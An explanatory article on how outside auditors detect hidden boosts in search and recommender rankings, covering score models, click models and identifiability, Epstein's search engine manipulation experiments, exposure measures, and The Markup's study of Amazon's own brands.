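# Detecting Hidden Objectives in Ranking Systems from the Outside

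## What is a hidden objective in a ranking system, and what can an outsider see of it?

A ranking system is software that selects items and puts them in order for a user. Search engines, online shops, video sites and social media feeds use ranking systems because they hold far more items than anyone could look through. YouTube users, for example, were uploading about 500 hours of video a minute in 2022 (Meßmer and Degeling, *Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs large platforms, defines a "recommender system" as any automated system that a platform uses to suggest information to users or determine that information's "relative order or prominence". This definition is broad enough to include search.

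The system ranks items by a score that the operator computes and outsiders cannot see. Operators usually disclose some of what goes into the score, such as relevance or predicted interest, but they may leave something out. A term that lifted the operator's own products, a named person or a political side would be part of the same calculation, and the user would still see only a list. Researchers, journalists and regulators try to find out from the lists whether such a term exists, in studies called algorithm audits. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, counted 62 audits of public systems, 25 of them on search, and Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176.

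### From the whole catalogue to a list

Large platforms build the list in stages. Moderation removes whatever breaks the platform's rules. The platform then picks candidates from what remains, using light computation because the pool can run to billions of items (Knight-Georgetown Institute, *Recommender Systems 101*, 2025). YouTube's engineers, quoted by Meßmer and Degeling, describe cutting a huge corpus to a few hundred videos with several methods running side by side. One matches topics, and another looks up which videos people have watched together. A heavier model then scores the value of showing each candidate to this user in this context, and the scores set the order. Last, the platform re-orders part of the list, for instance to keep similar items apart. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence, 2023), a study for the British regulator Ofcom, treats this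 re-ordering as a separate step.

The score is often a weighted sum. A model predicts the probability p that the user will take each of several actions (like the item, reply to it, share it, hide it), and the operator attaches a weight w to each action, negative for the unwelcome ones:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

In the code that the social network X published in August 2026, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. A 2 per cent chance of a reply therefore added as much to a post's score as a 20 per cent chance of a like. Platforms forecast these probabilities but choose the weights. They revise the weights frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, so an audit describes a system only as it was during the weeks it covered.

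An operator could favour its own items at any of these stages, and the stage affects what an outsider can observe. If the platform drops a rival's product during candidate selection, the outsider has no low rank to record, because the product is missing from the results along with billions of others that nobody expected to see. At the re-ordering stage, X's rules, by JOPR's reading, cut the score of an author's second post in a feed to 62.5 per cent of its value. An auditor who did not know about that rule might mistake the drop for a judgement on the post.

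### Hidden objectives and things that look like them

A hidden objective is a goal that affects how a system orders items and that the operator has not disclosed or has denied. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) opens with an early example from airline booking. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents across the United States could use to book flights on most airlines. Its employees learned that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, even when a better one was further down. A group at the company, practising what it called "screen science", then picked display criteria that matched the distinctive features of American's own flights, such as their connecting points. Agents and competitors noticed that the first flight was often an American one that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives, and two federal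 agencies opened antitrust investigations. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that displaying its own flights preferentially was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their ordering criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

A disclosed objective can have exactly the same arithmetic as a hidden one. In July 2026, X openly began to favour posts from mutuals (people who follow each other), as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*. JOPR puts the bonus at 15 points on top of the usual reply weight of 5, for original posts only. An auditor who compared mutuals with other accounts could find a real preference, but one that X had already disclosed.

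Side effects are harder to tell apart from hidden objectives. Facebook added emoji reactions to its like button in 2016 and later weighted them five times as heavily as a like because they seemed a better sign of attention. Critics blamed the weight for spreading misinformation and violent content, and Meßmer and Degeling write that users received less of both after Facebook reversed it. This could happen without anyone at Facebook wanting misinformation to rank higher. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a similar finding about X, whose feed treats users' outrage as interest and shows them more of what provoked it.

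A ranking system can also make plain errors, which Bandy calls "misjudgement" and illustrates with software that classifies political news as sports. If a classifier made that mistake more often with one newspaper than with another, the first paper's political stories would drop out of political feeds, and its editors would have good reason to suspect deliberate bias.

A side effect can become a hidden objective without any change to the code. This happens when an operator adopts a rule for good reasons, later discovers that the rule also helps its own products, and keeps it for that benefit.

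### A simple model of the score

Most of the reasoning about hidden objectives fits one formula:

score = δ + ψ × (1 if favoured, else 0) + noise

Here δ is the item's merit, its appeal to the user apart from its position. The favoured group is the set of items the suspected objective would push up, and the boost ψ is the amount the score adds to merit for items in that group. Noise is everything else that changes the score from one occasion to the next.

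In this example, five items have merits 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, the noise is zero, and the favoured item is the one with merit 7.

| Item | Merit δ | Score with ψ = 0.5 | Score with ψ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D (favoured) | 7 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Place of D** | fourth without a boost | fourth | third |

A boost shows up in the ranks only where it exceeds the gap between items. A boost of 1.5 moves D above C, but a boost of 0.5 leaves the order unchanged, even though it is just as deliberate.

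Ranks also show the boost only coarsely. With these merits, any boost between 1 and 2 puts D third, so even an auditor who knew all five merits could conclude only that ψ lies in that range. First place is even less informative, because every boost above 3 produces it. Sandvig and colleagues recount that in searches Edelman reported in 2010, Google Health came first for every health-related keyword he tried. Ranks like these can give a lower bound on a boost but not an upper bound.

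The auditor does not know the merits. If D ranks third, its merit could be 7 with a boost of 1.5, or 8.5 with no boost. Both cases produce the same list, so collecting more copies of it won't distinguish them. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a measure of merit that does not come from the ranking, or a way to change an item's favoured status without changing its merit.

Random noise in the scores makes a small boost easier to detect. Suppose each score includes an independent, normally distributed disturbance with a standard deviation of 1. D then outranks C in about 24 per cent of lists without a boost, and in about 36 per cent with a boost of 0.5. A boost too small to change the order of a noiseless list can therefore be detected from how often D outranks C, given enough lists and a good estimate of how often that would happen without the boost. Lists of closely matched items also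 help, because a small boost can more easily change their order.

The formula oversimplifies cases like SABRE. American's group did not have to add points for the airline's name, because it could choose criteria on which the airline's flights did well. We can still call the average gain of those flights ψ. But an auditor might compare only flights with the same kind of connection, thinking it fair to hold such features constant. If the preference worked through the connecting points, that comparison would remove the effect the auditor was looking for.

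### Causes of a position and consequences of a position

Two effects are easy to confuse. The first is that an item's features (relevance, price, age and, possibly, membership of the favoured group) affect its position, and ψ is part of this effect. The second is that the position affects what users do, which economists and computer scientists call the position effect. American's employees had seen the position effect when agents took the first flight on the screen, and it made a preference in the ordering valuable.

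Item D, which a boost of 1.5 lifted from fourth to third, now gets more views and sells more. If the operator cites those sales as proof that D deserved third place, it is counting the result of the boost as merit. An auditor who measures merit by raw sales or clicks makes the same mistake and will underestimate the boost or miss it. Scoring models learn from past behaviour, so a model that doesn't correct for position may predict high interest in D because D used to rank high. D could then keep its place for a while after the operator set ψ to zero. Click models are meant to separate the effects of position and merit by splitting the chance of a click into the chance that a user looks at an item and the chance that the user wants it.

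### What an audit may claim

Auditors who find that the favoured group ranks above other items may be making any of four claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim an outsider can make is that there is a tilt, a measured difference in rank or exposure, whatever its cause. Bandy's review describes several audits that found Google's results for political searches in the United States leaned slightly to the left, but Bandy adds that the finding is open to many interpretations. The articles Google had to choose from may have leaned the same way. Measuring even a tilt requires a baseline, and no neutral list exists to serve as one. Pattrn's researchers point out that a strictly chronological feed favours recent posts, people who post often and people in nearby time zones.

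A stronger claim is that the ranking system, rather than the supply of items or users' habits, causes the tilt. Watching what people see will rarely establish this. Pattrn's researchers classify most observational methods as descriptive and reserve causal conclusions for studies in which someone changes one thing and compares the outcome with a control.

A still stronger claim is that a specific term in the score, ψ, is responsible, rather than some innocent feature that the favoured items happen to share. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited X's published code, hold that methods working from outputs can show how a system behaves but not why. That may be a little too strict. These methods descend from field experiments that American government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common version for the job market, researchers send employers equivalent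 résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha, and a difference in replies suggests that the name is the cause. The obstacle to doing the same with a ranking system is practical, since a researcher cannot list a product as the platform's own.

The last claim is that someone intended the tilt. A system can also produce a tilt that its designers did not intend, as in Sandvig and colleagues' example of YouTube's "reply girls" from 2012. These uploaders gave their videos thumbnails of their own cleavage and marked them as responses to popular videos on topical subjects, which presumably made YouTube more likely to recommend them next. If the tactic spread, they argued, YouTube would come to link news and politics to breasts. This was an extrapolation, since no one had studied the effect. In their account, the system causes the pattern through a known feature, but its designers did not intend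 it. With SABRE, the evidence of intent came from Crandall's testimony. The flight lists raised the suspicion but could not have shown his reasons.

### Kinds of outside access

The usual classification of audit methods goes back to Sandvig and colleagues, who proposed five designs: reading the code, surveying or recording ordinary users, scraping, sock puppets, and paying a crowd of human testers. Bandy kept four of them, left user studies out, and added the "carrier puppet", a false user whose activity spills over onto real ones. Urman and colleagues later dropped that class in favour of "platform repurposing", the use of a platform's own functions as data, such as its statistics for advertisers. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) trace these revisions in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*. For the search for hidden objectives, the main kinds of access are these:

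- **Scraping:** a script sends queries or loads pages and records the lists, which yields data in bulk but, with nothing assigned at random, says little about causes.
- **Sock puppets:** the auditor runs accounts that pose as ordinary users and can vary one trait at a time, at the price of imitating real behaviour imperfectly.
- **User panels:** real people pass on what the platform showed them, often through a browser extension, though they differ from one another in many ways that the auditor does not observe.
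- **Data requests:** researchers ask the platform for internal records, and Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to non-public data that they need to assess systemic risks.
- **Code:** the auditor reads the ranking software itself, where the operator has published it or a regulator can compel it.

Legal concerns shaped this list as much as scientific ones did. Sandvig and colleagues feared that scraping and sock puppets would violate the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They preferred paid human testers partly because it is hard to prosecute a person for using a website. They also warned that reading the code may not reveal discrimination, because a real ranking program will not contain an explicit instruction to discriminate and its behavior depends on the data it runs on. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, but expert programmers disagreed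 in public about what that part did, and some tried to settle the question by running data through it and examining the output.

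## How strongly does position in a list steer clicks and opinions?

An operator gains from boosting a result only if the higher position changes what users do. Raw click counts suggest that position has a large effect. Of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, 32.5 per cent went to the first result, 17.6 per cent to the second, and only 8.5 per cent to all results after the first page. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson cited this analysis in a 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

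Such shares reflect merit as well as position. A search engine tries to put the best result first, so the first result would probably get the most clicks even if every user read every list to the end. The page break gives better evidence of a position effect. In the same data, the last result on the first page drew 140 per cent more clicks than the first result on the second page. Adjacent results should have similar merit on average, so most of the gap probably comes from users who never opened the second page.

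### Two models of a click

The simplest click model, the position-based model, separates the two influences by multiplying two chances:

chance of a click = θₖ × δ

Here θₖ is the chance that a user looks at rank k, whichever item is there. In this model, an item's merit, δ, is the chance that a user who looks at it wants it enough to click. If 60 per cent of users look at rank 2, and 20 per cent of those want the item enough to click, then 12 per cent of all users click it. The position effect of rank 3 compared with rank 1 is the ratio θ₃/θ₁.

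In the cascade model, a user reads from the top, considers each item in turn and stops at the first click. Nobody reaches rank 3 without passing over ranks 1 and 2, so

chance of a click at rank 3 = (1 − δ₁) × (1 − δ₂) × δ₃

In this model, an item with merit 0.3 at rank 3 gets a click from 24 per cent of users if the two items above it have merit 0.1 each, but from only 7.5 per cent if they have merit 0.5 each. The model suits searches for a single answer but fits badly where people open several products before they buy. Where it holds, an operator that puts an attractive product of its own at rank 1 takes clicks from everything below, while a dull product there would take far fewer.

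People may also click a high result because they trust the ranking. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) lists trust and the surrounding items among the influences on clicks in web search. The position-based model has no term for trust, so an analyst who uses it will attribute those extra clicks to attention.

### A fixed order hides merit

Suppose item A always stands at rank 1, where 10 per cent of users click it, and item B always stands at rank 3, where 5 per cent do. If we set θ₁ to 1, the position-based model can explain these two numbers in many ways. Here are three:

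| Explanation | θ₃ | Merit of A | Merit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position makes no difference | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Position makes all the difference | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B is the better item | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Every row predicts the observed clicks exactly. Data from another million users would give more precise estimates of the two click rates but wouldn't help us choose between the rows. Statisticians would say that B's merit is not identified, meaning that no amount of this kind of data could determine its value.

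Now let one item move. Users click it 10 per cent of the time at rank 1 and 5 per cent of the time at rank 3. Its merit is the same in both places, so it cancels:

θ₃/θ₁ = (θ₃ × δ)/(θ₁ × δ) = 0.05/0.10 = 0.5

Rank 3 gets half the attention of rank 1, and the same ratio applies to items that never moved between ranks. If 8 per cent of users click one of those items at rank 3, about 16 per cent would click it at rank 1. It therefore has more merit than an item that drew 10 per cent at rank 1, although its raw click rate is lower.

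The estimate needs a fair amount of data. After 1,000 showings at each rank, a 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.36 to 0.69, narrowing to 0.45 to 0.55 after 10,000.

The answer also depends on the form of the model. Many companies use an additive model, which adds a position term to a merit term in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click). Hager and colleagues study the usual way of building it, the two-tower model. One neural network scores the item, another scores its position and sometimes other viewing conditions such as the device, and the sum of the two scores determines the chance of a click. The fall from 10 to 5 per cent multiplies the odds by 0.47. For an item that 60 per cent of users click at rank 1, the additive model then predicts 42 per cent at rank 3, while the position-based model predicts 30 per cent. Both models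 fit the item that moved, so an analyst would have to watch a popular item move too in order to choose between them.

### Linking the positions

An analyst can compare items' merits even if not every item has appeared at every rank. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, proved the exact condition for the multiplicative model. It uses a graph in which each rank is a dot and a line joins two dots whenever some item has appeared at both ranks for the same query. The items' merits are identified, up to a common scale, if and only if the lines connect all the dots. An item that moved between ranks 1 and 2 and another that moved between 2 and 3 are enough to compare rank 1 with rank 3, because the two ratios can be multiplied. If ranks 4 and 5 exchange items only with each other, an analyst can compare the items there with one another but not with items ranked higher.

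Rank is often only part of what determines whether users look at a result. A result with a picture attracts more attention than a line of text, so each combination of rank and result type may need its own dot, which makes it much harder for all the dots to be connected. In TianGong-ST, a large set of real search data, Chen and colleagues found 20,704 such combinations, which fell into 2,900 disconnected groups.

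The gaps may fall where they most hinder the search for a hidden objective. Suppose an operator shows its own service in a special box, in a format that no rival's result ever gets. Because the box can't be compared with other placements, the click data cannot show whether it gets many clicks because the service is good or because the box is conspicuous.

A model can also predict clicks accurately but estimate merit inaccurately. In a simulation with two disconnected groups of positions, Chen and colleagues fitted three standard click models. All three predicted the clicks almost perfectly, but the correlation between estimated and true merit was only 0.58 to 0.83. Adding data on one item that was moved from one group of positions to the other raised the correlation to between 0.98 and 1. An operator therefore can't show that its model measures merit just by showing that it predicts clicks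 accurately.

Hager and colleagues extended the argument to the additive model. Their proof starts with items that appear only at rank 3. Adding any amount Δ to that rank's position term and subtracting Δ from each item's merit leaves their sum, and therefore the predicted clicks, unchanged. If an item appears at both rank 1 and rank 3, its merit can offset only one Δ, so both ranks' position terms must shift by the same amount. Once items link all the ranks, every position term must shift by the same Δ, which the analyst removes by fixing the position term of rank 1 at zero.

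They also proved that similar items can be used in place of items that change rank. Two hotels with nearly the same price, class and district, one usually at rank 2 and the other at rank 5, let an analyst compare those ranks almost as well as one hotel that moved between them. This works only if merit changes smoothly with the features, so that similar items have nearly equal merit. The possible error grows as the items become less similar. Adding features makes close matches rarer, but leaving features out also causes problems.

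To test the proofs, Hager and colleagues simulated a million user sessions on data from the Bing search engine, setting the odds of a click at rank k to 1/k of the odds at rank 1. They could not recover this pattern when they gave each item its own merit term and never varied the order, but every amount of random ordering they tried fixed the problem. When they instead predicted merit from features, they recovered the pattern even from a completely fixed order.

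### The influence of the existing ranking

Hager and colleagues showed that putting the best items on top does not by itself harm a click model's estimates, even though it makes merit and position correlated. If the positions are linked and the model describes users correctly, the ranking policy (the rule that ordered the items while clicks were collected) has no effect on the estimates. This correlation had been proposed as an explanation for why, as engineers had noticed, click models often got worse as the ranking that produced their data got better.

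If the click model is wrong, the ranking policy can add to the error when the model's mistakes correlate with placement, for instance when it underrates the items that the policy puts on top. Hager and colleagues produced this effect in several ways. In one simulation, the ranking policy used 136 features and the click model used only 100 of them. The estimated position effects were wrong, and the error grew as the ranking became less random. Giving more weight to items at ranks where they rarely appeared removed the error that the policy added, but not the error due to the faulty model, and it had no effect where the order never varied.

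The causes they mention include undocumented business rules, and a hidden boost would be one. Suppose an operator raises its own products in the ranking, and shoppers like those products less than their listed features suggest. A model that predicts merit from the features will predict more clicks at the top than actually occur. It will attribute the gap to position and underestimate how much attention the top ranks attract. It will also continue to overrate the operator's products, so their high places will look more deserved than they are. If shoppers like the products more than the features suggest, the error is reversed, and an honest ranking may appear to favor the operator unfairly.

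### Shuffles, swaps and accidental moves

The cleanest way to measure position effects is to shuffle the list at random. Every rank then holds items of the same average merit, so any difference in clicks between ranks must come from position. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some visitors hotels in random order. Hotels nearer the top got more clicks, but among visitors who had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. Position affected which hotels people looked at but not how they judged them, much as the position-based model assumes. On this evidence, boosting an operator's own hotels would raise their sales because more visitors would click on them, though those who clicked would be no more likely to book.

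Shuffling annoys users because it puts poor results on top. Swaps disrupt the list less, since the operator exchanges only two items for a random share of visitors and leaves the rest in place. Chen and colleagues showed that very few swaps are necessary. If the positions fall into K disconnected groups, K − 1 well-chosen swaps link them all, although each swapped item must then collect enough clicks in its new place. Popular items are the best choice because they need fewer showings. By the paper's formula, an item with click rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent at the two ranks needs over ten times as many showings as one with rates of 10 and 5 per cent.

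Operators can measure the effect of position without experiments by using changes in rank that happened anyway, for example because a site ran several ranking models at once. This is reliable only if the changes were unrelated to demand. If a shop moves umbrellas to rank 1 on rainy days, they will sell far better there, but some of the increase will be due to the rain.

When items never change position and experiments aren't allowed, an analyst can assume that adjacent ranks get equal attention. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, this assumption brought the correlation with true merit to 0.975. It worked less well when they applied it to ranks that were further apart.

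All these methods use click data, which outsiders mostly lack. An auditor who scrapes lists can see which items appeared at which ranks, but not how often users clicked them or how many people saw each list. The auditor could borrow a published attention curve, but this is risky because layouts and devices differ, and many published figures are raw click shares that reflect the items' merit as well as their position. Some researchers collect real clicks from volunteers who install a browser extension, which can also re-order a live page. Others build an imitation of the site, where they control the order and record everything users do.

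### Tilted results and undecided voters

Epstein and Robertson tested whether the order of search results can change what people think as well as what they click. They call this effect on opinion the search engine manipulation effect. For each of three laboratory experiments, they recruited 102 people in San Diego and asked them about Australia's 2010 election, which few of them knew anything about. Participants read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, rated both candidates and chose one. They then spent up to 15 minutes on Kadoodle, a mock search engine with 30 real results on five pages, before rating the candidates and choosing again.

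All participants could open the same 30 web pages. One group saw the pages favouring Gillard at the top of the list, starting with the most favourable, and the pages favouring Abbott at the bottom. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. In the second and third experiments, the researchers disguised the bias by swapping one result near the top with one from near the bottom, so that the first page held a single result for the other side. They repeated the third experiment online with 2,100 Americans. They then recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election and ranked results to favour one of the three main candidates.

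Their main measure, vote manipulation power, is the growth in the number of people who choose the favoured candidate:

vote manipulation power = (votes after − votes before) / votes before

In the first experiment, 31 of the 68 people who saw tilted results chose the favoured candidate before searching, and 46 did so afterwards. The number of supporters grew by 48.4 per cent, while their share of the group rose 22 percentage points, from 46 to 68 per cent. The published counts allow the same conversion for the other experiments.

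| Experiment | People who saw tilted results | Vote manipulation power | Gain in percentage points | Showed awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 48.4% | 22 | 25% |
| San Diego, light disguise | 68 | 63.3% | 28 | 15% |
| San Diego, stronger disguise | 68 | 36.7% | 16 | 0% |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 37.1% | 19 | 8.6% |
| India, during the election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 0.5% |

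The laboratory results are fragile, because 14 of the 15 extra votes in the first experiment came from the group whose search results favoured Gillard. Only 8 of that group's 34 members had chosen her at the start, so her support had plenty of room to rise by chance. The online study is much better evidence, because it was large and both candidates gained when the order favoured them.

The shares in the last column are too low, as Epstein and Robertson acknowledge. To avoid suggesting bias to participants, they asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them, and counted those who then described a bias in their own words. Someone who noticed the bias but didn't mind it would count as unaware. Noticing the bias also didn't protect people from it. In the online study, support for the favoured candidate grew by 45 per cent among those who noticed and by 36 per cent among the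 rest, though only 120 people had noticed.

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the online study with David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the rivals in Britain's 2015 election. Among 1,200 new participants, the vote manipulation power was 39.0 per cent, close to the earlier 37.1, and 8.1 per cent of participants showed awareness of the bias. Vote manipulation power fell to 22.1 per cent among another 1,200 who saw a banner warning that the results favoured one candidate, and to 13.8 per cent among a further 1,200 who saw both the banner and a label on each result. Only alternating the results between the candidates removed the effect.

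The effect also occurs outside elections. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested it on three other topics, using people without strong views about them. Support for the side favoured by the search results grew by 25.0 per cent on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, by 30.9 per cent on fracking and by 17.8 per cent on whether people are born gay. The researchers did not disguise the bias in the AI experiment, and 38.2 per cent of participants shown biased results noticed it.

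### Objections to the voting experiments

Kadoodle was a mock search engine whose users were instructed to research two politicians, and in the British replication they could not change the query. Epstein and Robertson reply that people behaved on it much as they do on a real search engine. Clicks by rank in the San Diego experiments had a correlation of 0.90 with those in the 300 million real clicks. This is a fair answer about browsing, but it does not show that people who look up a candidate on their own initiative would be equally easy to persuade.

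The participants were also undecided, and in most of the experiments they knew little about the candidates. Familiarity matters. In the American online study, vote manipulation power was 38.7 per cent among people who hardly knew the candidates and 19.3 per cent among those who said they knew them well. In India, where the campaign was real and the candidates were household names, it was 10.6. Epstein and Robertson answer that undecided voters can settle a close election. They estimate the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn in a two-person race as

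margin = share of voters online × share of those who are undecided × vote manipulation power

If 80 per cent of voters are online, 10 per cent of those are undecided and the vote manipulation power is 25 per cent, the margin is 2 per cent. With India's vote manipulation power of 10.6 per cent, the margin falls to about 0.85 per cent, which would still decide some elections.

They also report a higher figure for India, 19.8 per cent, which leaves out 56 people in demographic groups that moved away from the favoured candidate. They reason that a real manipulator would not send tilted results to such groups. But they chose the groups after seeing the responses. Dropping groups that moved the wrong way raises the average in any noisy data, so 10.6 per cent is the safer number.

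Participants in the early studies saw biased results once, for a few minutes, and answered questions immediately afterwards. Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect might fade within hours, but they expect that real voters, who would see similar results for weeks, would shift more. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested part of this prediction in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, using data collected in May 2016 from Americans who had not yet chosen between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Over three successive searches, vote manipulation power rose from 14.3 to 20.2 to 22.6 per cent. Each search added less than the one before, which counts against the researchers' suggestion that the effects simply add up. Because participants answered after each search, the experiment provides little evidence of how long the change lasts.

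A more important limit for audits is that the tilt in these experiments was extreme. In the British study, all fifteen results for one candidate came before the first result for the other. The experiments therefore don't show what effect a slight tilt in real search results would have, and the effect need not shrink in proportion. They also don't show whether any search engine has tilted its results, which Epstein, Newland and Tang set aside as beyond the scope of their paper. All the replications described here involve Epstein's own institute, in one case with co-authors from Northeastern University.

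### Answers in place of lists

Search engines and voice assistants now often give an answer directly, so users have less of a list to read. Epstein's group has tested simulated versions. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, vote manipulation power was 44.1 per cent among participants who saw only biased search results and 48.7 per cent among those who also saw an answer box, a difference that chance could easily explain. The box did reduce the number of results people clicked on, from an average of 4.25 without it to 3.35 with it.

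Spoken answers had larger effects. Epstein, Newland and Tang describe an experiment in which one biased exchange with a simulated Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, produced a shift of 43.8 per cent, and six produced 65.8 per cent. The share of participants who thought the answers might be biased rose from 4.9 per cent after one answer to 40.7 per cent after six. In the three researchers' own experiment, also with a simulated Alexa, vote manipulation power rose from 72.1 to 98.6 per cent over three rounds. Both assistants gave answers prepared by researchers, so the results do not carry over directly to a chatbot that writes its own replies and lets users argue back.

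The order of videos seems to matter too. In the first experiment in *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, which tested the ordering of YouTube videos about two Australian politicians, vote manipulation power was 51.5 per cent.

A single answer is harder for an auditor to study than a list. It has no second position to compare with the first, and a satisfied user doesn't click on anything, so the click models above can't be applied.

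### Measuring tilt as exposure

Many audits summarise a tilt as a difference in mean rank, which can mislead because attention falls steeply near the top of a list and slowly further down. A move from second place to first usually gains more attention than a move from eighth to seventh, though each changes the mean rank by the same amount. Exposure accounts for this. To compute it, the auditor assigns each rank the probability θ that a user looks at it, then adds up these probabilities for the ranks that the favoured group holds.

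Take a list of eight products, two of them the platform's own, with these chances of a look:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The values add up to 3.65. Three possible placements of the platform's two products compare as follows:

| Ranks of the platform's products | Mean rank | Exposure | Share of all exposure |
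|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 3.5 | 0.90 | 25% |
| 1 and 6 | 3.5 | 1.28 | 35% |
| 1 and 8 | 4.5 | 1.20 | 33% |

When the platform's two products are at ranks 3 and 4, they make up a quarter of the items and get a quarter of the attention. Moving them to ranks 1 and 6 raises their exposure by 42 per cent but leaves their mean rank at 3.5. Moving them to ranks 1 and 8 worsens their mean rank to 4.5, yet they still get a third more exposure than at ranks 3 and 4. An auditor who looked only at mean rank would miss the gain in the first case and report a disadvantage in the second.

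In the voting experiments, every group could open the same 30 pages, so counting the results for each candidate would have shown no difference between the groups. Epstein and colleagues scored their British lists with a measure by Kulshrestha and colleagues that takes rank into account. On a scale from −5 for Cameron to +5 for Miliband, the two tilted lists scored −2.86 and +2.83, and the alternating list scored −0.39.

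The weak point of any exposure measure is the curve, because an outsider rarely knows the true θ values and has to borrow or assume them. Mean rank has the same problem, since it assumes that attention falls by the same amount with every step down the list. A careful auditor can calculate the tilt with both a steep curve and a flat one, and check whether the conclusion holds for both. Page breaks need separate treatment, because the clicks at the start of this section suggest that a product gains far more by moving from the top of page two to the bottom of page one than it usually would from a single step at that depth.

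Exposure also depends on how many people see each list. A boost in one very popular search may bring the operator more attention than the same boost in a thousand rare ones. A platform can also show different lists to different users, and Epstein and Robertson warn that results could look balanced to a regulator but be heavily tilted for the voters who are easiest to sway. An auditor who weights every scraped list equally measures the tilt of the average list, which may be quite different from the tilt the average user sees.

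## Can a hidden preference be read from ranks and item features?

Scraped result lists contain no clicks, so an auditor with only the lists cannot fit a click model. But the lists usually give each item's price, star rating, number of reviews and delivery date, which all affect how much shoppers want it. In a rank regression, the auditor uses these features in place of merit and checks whether favoured items rank higher than other items with the same features. Economists call this conditioning on observables.

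The auditor first runs many searches and records the rank of every item, with 1 at the top. Next come the features of each item, plus a marker, A, which is 1 for items in the favoured group and 0 for the rest. A computer then finds the numbers that make this equation predict the ranks best:

rank = α × A + γ₁ × price + γ₂ × rating + … + a constant for each search + error

Finally, the auditor reads α, the marker's coefficient, as the effect of belonging to the favoured group. The separate constant for each search limits the comparison to items in the same list, so kettles are compared only with other kettles. If α is −4, favoured items appear four places nearer the top, on average, than other items in the same list with the same recorded features.

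The coefficient α is measured in places, whereas the boost ψ is measured in points of score. How many places a boost moves an item depends on how close the competing items' scores are, so α can at best show the direction of the boost and how far it moved items in these particular lists.

### When the coefficient is not the boost

The recorded features must include everything that affects rank and differs between the two groups. If one is missing,

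estimated α = true effect + (places per unit of the missing feature) × (gap in that feature)

where the gap is between favoured items and other items with the same recorded features. Suppose a shop moves an item down one place for every percentage point of customers who return it, and customers return the shop's own products four points less often than similar-looking rivals. An auditor who can't see returns will find an α of −4 although there is no boost.

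The equation must also have the right shape. Suppose rivals' products priced at $10 appear at rank 10 and those priced at $30 appear at rank 50. A straight line through these points predicts rank 30 for a $20 product. If the true relation is curved and $20 products belong at rank 20, a shop whose own products all cost $20 will seem to lift them by ten places, even if it gives them no preference.

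The hardest condition to meet concerns what the auditor should leave out, because sales and review counts are partly products of past rank. Take the earlier model of the score, without its noise:

score = δ + ψA

Sales reflect merit, but they also reflect the extra attention that the boost brought in the past (cψ, where c is the part of the boost that feeds through to sales) and any extra sales that the favoured group gets from advertising (a):

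sales = δ + cψA + aA

An auditor who controls for sales instead of merit is in effect fitting

score = sales + [(1 − c)ψ − a]A

With ψ = 1 and c = 0.4, the marker's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.6 even without advertising. If advertising lowers it by another 1.2, the coefficient becomes −0.6, and a real boost looks like a penalty.

Leaving sales out can be just as wrong. If the operator's formula takes sales as an input, as in score = sales + ψA, the auditor has to control for sales to recover ψ. The two formulas can produce identical lists from identical sales, so the auditor can't tell from the lists which one the operator uses.

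### Amazon's brands and the top spot

Most rank studies of this kind concern Amazon, which sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics and Solimo, alongside other companies' brands. Congressional investigators once asked Amazon whether its algorithm uses the fact that a product is one of Amazon's own brands. According to The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, Amazon answered in writing that the algorithm "did not take into account the factors described".

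The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results* (2021) describes a test of that answer. On one day in January 2021, reporters ran 11,342 popular searches without logging in and kept the 3,492 whose first page included an Amazon brand or a product sold only on Amazon. These products made up 5.8 per cent of the results but took 19.5 per cent of the top spots. Advertisers had bought most of the other top spots. Among unpaid results, Amazon's products were about 7 per cent of the items and held 48 per cent of the first places. The Markup's accompanying story, *Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better Rated Products* (2021), reported that some ranked above rivals with better ratings and more reviews.

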